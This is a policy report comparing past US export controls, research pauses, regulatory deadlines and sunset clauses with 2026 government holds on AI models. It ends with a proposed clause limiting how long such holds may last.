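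On 6 January 2020 BIS used the series for a type of AI software that learns to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. The definition was narrow, covering only programs that let the user mark examples of an object, adjust those examples for differences such as scale and colour, train a neural network on them and use the network to find the object in new images. Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence.

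BIS extended the classification in January 2021 and again in January 2022, so a one-year control lasted at least three years. Like NOAA, BIS used every extension the ordinary procedure allowed.

The series has features that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic lacked, most importantly a public definition and an expiry date. BIS's January 2020 rule publicly defined a kind of software, so any company could check whether its product was covered. Such a definition would be harder to write for hacking ability in a general-purpose model, because the same model also writes letters and debugs spreadsheets.

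### An export law that expired and stayed in force

Most of these export controls rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress gave the Act an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the law from time to time. The Act expired on 20 August 1994 because Congress could not agree on a replacement.

The controls continued because, the day before, President Clinton had issued an executive order keeping the export regulations in effect under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law gives a president economic powers during a national emergency, which ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Bureau of Export Administration's encryption rule of January 2000 lists a renewal notice for every August from 1995 to 1999.

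Congress revived the Act in November 2000, but it expired again in August 2001 and President Bush declared a new emergency. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. In all, the country ran its export controls under emergency powers for about 23 years. The 2018 law, which the Commerce Department relied on in June 2026, has no expiry date.

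Congress intended the expiry date to force a debate, expecting that the prospect of losing the controls altogether would be unacceptable enough to produce one. The emergency power removed that pressure. A sunset clause in an AI law could fail in the same way if officials can reimpose the restriction under another law the next day. The export case is a slightly unfair test, since few people in either party wanted to abolish export controls entirely. They disagreed about the details, and renewing the controls each year was easier than resolving those disagreements.

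### Intended and actual duration

| Control | Intended length | Actual length | What ended or prolonged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to export 56-bit encryption in return for key-recovery plans | Two years, to 31 December 1998 | Two years | A new rule kept the permission and dropped the plans |
| Wait before exporting reviewed encryption, from January 2000 | 30 days for each product | 30 days unless the bureau intervened | The deadline; a later rule removed the wait for many countries |
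| Patent secrecy orders | One year, renewable | Often many years; 6,471 in force in September 2024 | Renewal by the agency that wanted the order |
| GPS Selective Availability | No date in 1990; from 1996, an intention to stop by 2006 | About 10 years, to May 2000 | A presidential decision in the first year of yearly reviews |
| Temporary conditions on new imaging satellites | One year, normally three at most | About three years for many conditions from 2020 | The time limit and a NOAA decision |
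| Temporary classification of AI software for satellite images | One year | At least three years | Two extensions by BIS |
| Emergency powers in place of the expired export law | One year at a time | About 23 years, in two periods | A permanent law in 2018 |

The controls with a firm time limit, or with a default of release that took some effort to override, came closest to their intended length. Those that an agency could renew by notice lasted longest. Seven controls are too few to prove a rule, and they are not a random sample, since they all come from one country and left public records. The government also loosened its GPS and encryption controls within four months of each other, under a president who wanted to promote online business and at a time when the United States had no close military rival.

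The controls that ended also had commercial opponents. Shipping companies wanted accurate GPS, software companies wanted to sell encryption and satellite companies wanted to sell pictures. Few people lobby for the release of a secret patent application, because few know it exists. Restrictions on the general release of an AI model resemble the controls that ended, since hundreds of millions of people noticed when Fable 5 disappeared. Restrictions on the strongest hacking abilities are closer to patent secrecy, because most of the public has never used those abilities and many of the companies best placed to complain already have trusted access.

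Time limits from these older controls can also be too long for AI. A one-year classification made sense for satellite software in 2020. But in 2026 open-weight models were months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a single one-year term could outlast the advantage it was meant to protect. The encryption rule's 30-day period would suit AI better.

Officials could also measure most of the older technologies with a single number, such as key length, metres of error or pixel size, so they could loosen a limit step by step and know what they were giving up. Hacking ability has no such measure, and a model can turn out to be more capable than the tests suggested. That is a reason to allow extensions in an AI review, but not to let the reviewer grant itself extensions without limit, as patent agencies do.

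### Voluntary restraint in cryptography, 1980 and 2026

Governments have also asked researchers to withhold their work voluntarily. In the late 1970s, university mathematicians began to publish strong encryption methods, a subject previously left largely to the National Security Agency. The US government first tried compulsion, and in 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a patent application that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had filed for an encryption device. It withdrew the order within about two months, after an outcry in universities and the press.

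The NSA then tried persuasion. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. In February 1981 the group recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper and would explain its concerns as far as secrecy allowed. A committee of five could advise on disagreements, but the author was free to publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

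Some researchers took part in the scheme, and others ignored it. It had no end date and gradually fell out of use, while open research on cryptography grew into a large academic field. Because every author could leave at any time, a voluntary review like this could not easily turn into a lasting block, but it also could not have stopped a determined author from publishing something dangerous.

The question arose again in 2026 over mathematics done by AI models. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

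In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

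They neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to both the models they sell and those they use in-house, to keep them from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption.

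Accounts of the government's role in this differ. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios on 6 December that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both sides may be describing the same conversations, since a request to confine research to a small team could look like a pause to researchers outside that team.

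Whatever the NSA asked for, the restrictions that the companies have confirmed have no end date. They could reasonably end once important systems have moved to post-quantum cryptography, because most of the danger from the findings would then have passed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they did not say that they would publish the methods or relax the new safeguards once others had done the same. Waiting for everyone to move would take much longer, and even then an attacker could use the methods to read old messages intercepted and stored before the move.

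The companies in the 2026 case are also less free to refuse than professors were under the 1981 scheme. A professor who ignored the NSA's advice risked little, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the government's goodwill to release their models, as the June export controls had shown. The companies also control access to the models that made the discoveries, so their restraint also restricts every outside researcher who would have used those models for similar work.

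VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He named none of them. If he is right, the five public cases of 2026 are only some of that year's holds. Outsiders can track the number of patent secrecy orders each year, but they have no such figures for holds on AI models.

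## Precedents in biological research

Biologists have paused risky experiments several times since the 1970s, sometimes by agreement among themselves and sometimes because the US government stopped funding the work. These pauses resemble the 2026 holds more than most controls on information technologies do, because the people who called them wanted time to judge a danger that nobody had measured.

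### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant* DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some researchers feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread tumour-virus genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter in the journal Science. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early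 the next year, so the pause had a loose condition for ending and a rough date for discussing it.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA experiments. They could not show that the experiments were safe, because hardly anyone had tested the risks. Most of them agreed to resume work anyway, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few had to be postponed.

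In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments. Evidence then accumulated that the early fears were exaggerated. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, for example, and when NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, the DNA was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH first relaxed the guidelines in late 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria.

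The guidelines are still in force and will remain so until NIH finishes a new policy. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The seven-month pause led to about fifty years of rules, most of which became less strict.

### H5N1 bird flu, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made it more contagious in ferrets, which scientists use to model how disease might spread among humans (KFF Health News, *Federal Moratorium Lifted On Funding To Make Germs More Lethal*).

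Both teams had papers awaiting publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would then need a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them.

Nobody managed to set up such a system. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting concluded that it was not practical in the near term and favoured publishing in full after a delay. The US board reconsidered in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated his manuscript as controlled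 technology. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and their precautions, and to let governments and international bodies decide what rules should apply. The scientists could not end the pause on schedule because they were waiting for those decisions. WHO published advice on laboratory safety in July 2012, but some governments took longer to decide.

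The scientists ended the pause in January 2013, about a year after it began. They said its aims had been met in some countries, but that colleagues should keep waiting where the authorities had not yet decided on conditions. That included anyone with US funding. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government released two documents on its new policies on 21 February.

### The funding pause of 2014

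*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but in policy debates the term usually means experiments that may make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters say these experiments help scientists prepare vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Critics say that they have produced few of those benefits and that an accident could start a pandemic.

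Accidents at government laboratories made the second argument harder to dismiss. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two from the summer of 2014. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. In the other, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room.

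On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It set no end date. The pause would last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

It is hard to establish how many projects the moratorium stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) says that an NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, but does not identify with certainty which of 36 initial projects were put on hold. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the number as 21. NIH director Francis Collins used the same figure and said that 10 of the 21 later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. On those numbers, 11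 projects stayed on hold throughout.

The advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance based on them in January 2017. The pause continued for another eleven months while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, wrote its own procedure. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day HHS published the procedure. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, reported that some experts still wanted to know how researchers should publish risky findings responsibly, the question that had started the H5N1 dispute six years earlier.

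### The case-by-case review of 2017

Under the new procedure, a funding agency had to refer a proposal to HHS if the research was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". An HHS panel then weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The pause had affected 21 projects, but the definitions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Researchers may have stopped proposing such work, and agencies may have failed to refer it. GAO found that HHS had given agencies no standard for deciding what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

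An agency that wanted to fund a project could decide that nobody else needed to review it. A later GAO audit, *High Risk Research* (2026), reported that HHS had still not adopted GAO's 2023 recommendations by December 2025. The review was permanent, but so few proposals entered it that its existence was little evidence of how carefully the government was checking the research.

### The suspension of 2025

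On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed another order to stop funding, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. The suspension would last "at least until" the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy completed a new policy, which the order required within 120 days. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such research.

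NIH suspended 40 existing projects in July. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research thought NIH had chosen badly. The list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed the research, accused the NIH staff responsible for virology of failing to report their own projects. According to Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, at least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research, and NIH had flagged another 172 awards on various subjects for possible suspension.

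The White House missed the 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. The discussions he took part in were mostly about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

The order set officials a deadline but did not specify what would happen to the suspended projects if they missed it. The suspension lasted until there was a policy, so each week of delay prolonged it. This burdened the researchers rather than the officials who had missed the deadline.

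### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued instructions for carrying out the policy and have set up a new review body. The words "at least until" in the 2025 order allowed for this, but anyone who had expected the policy itself to end the suspension now had to wait for those two further conditions to be met.

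The policy divides the suspended research in two. It permanently bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such an outcome can get funding after a case-by-case review:

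1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal could fall under the policy, and the institution certifies the statement.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan changes that would keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. The new body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Urgent reviews should take no more than 30 days.
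4. The funding agency decides.

The body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not need review, which closes part of the gap in the 2017 procedure. A researcher who makes a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the 90 days are only a target, and the policy specifies no consequence if the body misses it. The White House must review the whole policy at least every four years, but the policy stays in force if that review doesn't happen.

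Scientists disagreed about how much research the policy would stop. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thought agencies could apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

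The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for the instructions, 180 days (mid-January 2027) in one place and 120 days (17 November 2026) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the shorter period and says the suspension will end as soon as both steps are complete. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page updated after 19 August 2026, still listed the flagged projects as paused.

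### What ended the pauses

| Pause | Announced length | Actual length | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them | About 7 months | Containment rules graded by risk |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | About a year; 13 months for US-funded work | National rules on safety and funding |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy, with no date | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
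| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | More than 15 months by late August 2026 | A ban on some research and case-by-case review of the rest, once both are in place |

The first three pauses ended when someone wrote a standing rule, and the fourth is supposed to end the same way. The danger did not have to go away first. The best evidence that recombinant DNA was fairly safe came after work had resumed. H5N1 was no less deadly in January 2013 than a year earlier, and GAO found broad agreement in 2026 that gain-of-function research can still be risky.

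The 2026 holds on AI models have followed a similar course. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 when Anthropic agreed to continuing duties, such as reporting malicious activity, although nobody thought jailbreaks had ended. A review can in this way lead to permanent conditions without anyone deciding on a ban, and people who ask only whether the hold has ended will miss them.

Supporters of such pauses would reply that this outcome is a success, because a pause stops useful work along with dangerous work and is meant to give people time to write better rules. They would consider lasting conditions a reasonable burden if most of the work can resume.

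The history of recombinant DNA research supports this reply well. Research flourished under the guidelines, and NIH loosened them as evidence came in, because an advisory committee met regularly to consider changes and scientists ran experiments to test whether the precautions were necessary. The 2017 review supports the reply less well, because almost three years after auditors told HHS how to fix the review, HHS had not done so. A standing rule will stay as strict or as lax as it began unless someone has the duty to revise it and new evidence keeps coming in.

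### How a model differs from an experiment

A pathogen experiment happens in a particular laboratory, and a committee can read the plan before work starts. A panel that saw three proposals in five years could examine each one at length. Hundreds of millions of people can use a single AI model, each for many purposes, so no committee could review each use. Permanent conditions for a model therefore have to rely on automatic classifiers or tiers of user access.

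A model can also be copied, and as with GPT-2, nobody can recall the copies. This makes a model more like the H5N1 papers than the experiments, since a published method cannot be recalled either. But a model on a developer's own servers is easier to control than a paper. The plan to share details of the flu research only with approved scientists failed partly because it needed a new international system to decide who could see them and keep them secret. With trusted access, approved users never receive the model itself, so they cannot pass it on.

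Governments could stop biologists more easily than they can stop AI developers, because most of the biologists depended on public grants. But the 2014 and 2025 suspensions did not bind privately funded laboratories, and according to the July 2026 policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so to hold back a model, the US government has to persuade the company or use a different legal power, as it did with export controls in June 2026.

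The 1974 pause also depended on restraint by a small group of scientists, most of whom worked at universities and had no product to sell. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. A voluntary hold on a model is therefore likely either to need an agreement among several developers or to be shorter than the biologists' pauses, leaving less time to write the rule that should replace it.

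## Time limits, sunset clauses and conditions for release

The US pauses on risky biology research lasted until officials had written new rules, and the officials faced no consequences for being late. Reviews of drug trials, mergers and foreign investments have firmer deadlines. These reviews differ mainly in what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline.

### Four deadlines and their defaults

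A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a *clinical hold*. The FDA can order a hold only for reasons listed in the regulations, such as an unreasonable risk of injury or too little information to judge the risks. Before ordering a hold, it must try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious danger.

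The FDA's procedure protects a company from a slow review at the start, but not once the FDA has ordered a hold. A company that sends a complete response to the FDA's objections should get a written answer within 30 days, but if the FDA misses that deadline, the hold continues. After a year on hold, the FDA can make the application inactive, and after five inactive years it can propose to terminate it.

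Large mergers have a different procedure, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs with the Justice Department:

1. The companies file details of the deal and wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy.
2. One of the two agencies takes the case. It can end the wait early, let it run out or send a "Second Request", a formal demand for more information.
3. After a Second Request, the companies must wait until they have "substantially complied", and then usually another 30 days. They can agree to a longer wait.
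4. The companies may then complete the deal unless the agency has obtained a court order to stop it.

The agency can therefore lengthen the review, but it has to persuade a judge to block a merger and cannot stop one by doing nothing. The companies also control part of the timetable, because the second 30 days start only when they have handed over the information.

Companies hoping to avoid a Second Request can extend the first waiting period by withdrawing their filing and resubmitting it within two business days. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025*, they can do this once, without paying another fee, and it gives the agency 30 more days. The agency can also ask them to do it, as Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Calls on Congress to Modernize HSR Act and Extend Waiting Periods* explains, so a "voluntary" extension may not be the company's idea.

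The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks whether foreign investments threaten national security. It has 45 days for a review and, if necessary, 45 more for an investigation. In extraordinary circumstances, the head or deputy head of a lead agency can ask in writing for one 15-day extension. The president has 15 days to announce a decision on any case the committee refers.

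These periods add up to 120 days at most, but a case can take longer. Companies can withdraw a notice with the committee's approval and file it again, which starts a new review. They withdrew 61 notices in 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Government shutdowns also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total that year, according to CFIUS.

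If the committee clears a deal, the companies get a *safe harbor*, meaning that the government will not review the deal again except in special cases, such as a false statement in the filing. The companies do not get this protection if the committee simply doesn't respond.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes on the deadline, even though attackers can then read about a flaw that has not been fixed.

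| Review | Time limit | If the deadline passes without action | How it can take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | 30 days | The trial may start | The FDA orders a hold, which then lasts until the FDA lifts it |
| Merger | Usually 30 days | The companies may complete the deal | A Second Request, or withdrawing and refiling |
| Foreign investment | 45 days, then up to 45 more, then 15 for the president | The companies get no safe harbor | One 15-day extension, refiling or a government shutdown |
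| Software flaw | 90 days | Google publishes the flaw | A fix in time delays publication until 30 days after the fix |

The White House order of June 2026 also sets a 30-day limit, but it does not state what happens if the reviewer has not decided by then. The merger procedure is the best model for AI because it lets a reviewer ask for more time in hard cases but requires the reviewer to go to court to block a merger permanently.

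### What deadlines do to the quality of a review

A reviewer who is short of time may approve something too early. The best-known evidence comes from drug approval, a later stage than the trials described above. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund FDA reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to finish each review by a set date.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. It found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one form discontinued by the manufacturer.

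These estimates were very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true figure could have been a small increase or a very large one. FDA staff disputed the study in the same journal, arguing that its data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. The authors corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger study that also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

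The researchers could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Difficult drugs may have longer reviews that finish near the deadline, and may cause more problems later, even if the deadline itself has no effect. But the most difficult reviews should often run past the deadline, and those drugs were in the comparison group. It seems likely that the deadlines did some harm, though the original odds ratios don't reliably measure how much.

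This harm occurred even though a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its approval deadline. Promising to finish by a certain date was enough to put the agency under pressure, so an AI review with a target date could have the same problem even if missing that date didn't trigger automatic release.

A deadline may also make reviewers object too readily. When the FDA wrote its rules on clinical holds, some commenters wanted most holds to wait until the company had used up its appeals. The agency answered in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that its procedures had to suit a system that "gives reviewers little time to decide". The final rules let a hold take effect at once. That is fair when the deadline is short, but it also lets overworked reviewers protect themselves by ordering a hold.

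For AI, these findings favour a short first deadline that can be extended for a stated problem. The extension would give reviewers time for the few difficult models, which they would have to guess about under a single short deadline. A single long deadline would also give them that time, but it would delay every model.

### Sunset clauses

A deadline limits a single review, while a sunset clause limits the rule or power behind it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal in practice because passing a law is much harder than blocking one. A sunset clause shifts that harder task from the law's opponents, who would otherwise have to pass a repeal, to its supporters, who have to pass a renewal.

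Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit new risks. Lawmakers know little about such risks at first, and people often overestimate a danger that has just frightened them. A temporary law lets the government act at once and decide again when it knows more. It also gives companies a reason to be honest with lawmakers, whom they will have to deal with again at renewal.

This description fits the AI holds of 2026 well. In June, officials had to act on a jailbreak report whose seriousness was disputed, and within weeks they knew much more about it.

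Gersen also sees drawbacks. Lawmakers may examine a temporary bill less carefully, and opponents of a law that will soon expire have less reason to fight it. But if the term is long, everyone treats the law as permanent until the last year or so. Many American states passed general sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews took a lot of work, and critics complained that they abolished only trivial regulations.

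Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. More recent evidence from American states is mixed. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Quandt) summarises a 2025 study that found that economic gains were most consistent when sunset clauses applied to whole agencies, although the gains varied a lot between states. Quandt concludes that the clauses work when people believe the rule will expire and when renewal takes a deliberate decision, and that the date is otherwise only symbolic.

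The effect of a sunset clause also depends on what would replace the expired rule. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, whether lawmakers renew a temporary policy depends less on that policy than on whether key lawmakers can accept the permanent one that would apply without it. If the permanent policy is a complete ban, even lawmakers who dislike a temporary permit will renew it. A sunset clause for AI holds therefore has to specify what the developer may do the day after the power expires and which other powers the government keeps.

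### The Patriot Act and national emergencies

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006.

Of the other two, one let investigators obtain business records and the other let them follow a suspect who kept changing phones. Congress repeatedly extended both, along with a third provision from 2004. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provisions next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then restored them without the mass collection. They expired again in March 2020 because the House and the Senate could not agree on terms,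 although investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

The sunset clause changed little at first, but eventually led to a real reform and then to expiry. Lawmakers who wanted the reform could use the deadline to press for it, and they knew from the leak what the government had been doing. Without that information, the 2015 renewal might have changed as little as the earlier ones.

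US national emergencies show how an expiry date can fail. Under a 1976 law, the president only has to publish a notice and inform Congress to renew one each year. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later. Because the president both uses the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, the annual renewal does little to limit them.

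The same law also contains a *review without expiry*. Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider whether each emergency should end, but the emergency continues if Congress does not meet. For decades Congress largely ignored this duty. In 2019 the House and Senate voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override the veto. In 2023 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency about a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

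Reviewing a restriction that has no expiry date can be useful if the reviewers want to do it, as the committee that loosened the rules on recombinant DNA did. But the restriction stays in place if they skip the review, so this offers much weaker protection than a restriction that expires unless somebody outside the agency renews it.

### Other devices

Deadlines and sunset clauses work better with some further rules, each of which can also fail by itself.

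*Written reasons* let a developer know what to fix. The FDA must briefly explain a clinical hold when it orders one and send a full written explanation within 30 days. A full explanation on day 30 would have been too late for Fable 5, which was back on sale by then. Unless the rule requires evidence, an agency can also meet the duty with a vague phrase, such as Commerce's "appropriate safeguards".

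*An exit condition set at the start* stops the reviewer from demanding something new each time the developer meets the last demand. The FDA normally lifts a hold when the company corrects the deficiencies the agency cited. For an AI model, the condition could be a test result, a limit on the severity of known jailbreaks or, for flaws in other people's software, a list of patches. The June order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate patches, which could supply the figures. A developer may repair only what the test measures, so the reviewer needs to be able to add a condition if it finds a new problem, but not merely because it has changed its mind.

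*Renewal by a higher official* makes extensions less convenient. CFIUS, for example, needs a signature from the top of an agency for its 15-day extension. But seniority is not enough, since national emergencies keep being renewed even though the president must do it personally. The official should also need *new evidence*, such as a recent test in which the weakness still worked, because the developer may have fixed the problem since the report that prompted the hold.

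*Restrictions that narrow over time* return a model to some users while the review continues. Commerce did this on 26 June, when it let selected US institutions use Mythos 5. But large companies and government agencies are likely to get access first, and they then have less reason to complain on behalf of everyone else. A partial release should therefore leave the deadline for the remaining users unchanged.

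An appeal helps if it is fast and goes to someone who did not order the hold. The hold can continue during the appeal, because a dangerous model could cause harm before the appeal ends.

*Protection from a second review* would resemble the CFIUS safe harbor. Anthropic's side said the government had approved Fable 5 before its launch, but the developer had no such protection when officials ordered the model offline three days later. A safe harbor would still let the government act on a new finding.

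*Published totals* let outsiders see whether temporary holds are becoming permanent. CFIUS keeps individual cases confidential but must report the numbers each year, which is how outsiders know that refiling has increased. Since July 2025, Project Zero has gone further by publicizing individual cases on a trial basis (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it tells the public that it has done so, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. A government could announce a hold on a model in the same way. Publicity alone does not end restrictions, however, as the growing number of patent secrecy orders shows.

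Several of the 2026 proposals for AI use some of these devices, and De Mooy's uses the most. Her proposal and the one for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make release the default. The Center for American Progress's proposal relies more on the courts and Congress. After its experience in June, Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" written into regulation that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

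### A model clause

The following hypothetical clause combines these devices. It covers government holds on models that run on the developer's own servers.

1. An agency may hold a finished model for up to 30 days. The period starts when the developer provides the access and documents on a published list. If the model is already on sale, it starts when the agency orders the hold.
2. Within three days of finding a problem or ordering a model offline, the agency must give the developer written reasons. These must include the evidence, the abilities and users concerned, and a test that would end the hold. The agency may add a test later only if it finds a new problem.
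3. The hold may cover only those abilities and users, if the developer can separate them from the rest.
4. The hold ends when a tester from outside the agency confirms that the model has passed, or on day 30, whichever comes first.
5. A senior official from outside the office that ordered the hold may extend it by 30 days, at most twice. Each extension requires a test from the previous seven days showing that a serious problem remains.
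6. After 90 days, only a court may continue the restriction, for up to six months at a time.
7. The developer may appeal at any time to a body outside the agency, which must decide within ten days. The hold continues during the appeal.
8. The government may not use another law to hold the model because of the same finding.
9. The agency must announce each hold and its deadline within a week, and publish the number, length and outcome of all holds every year.

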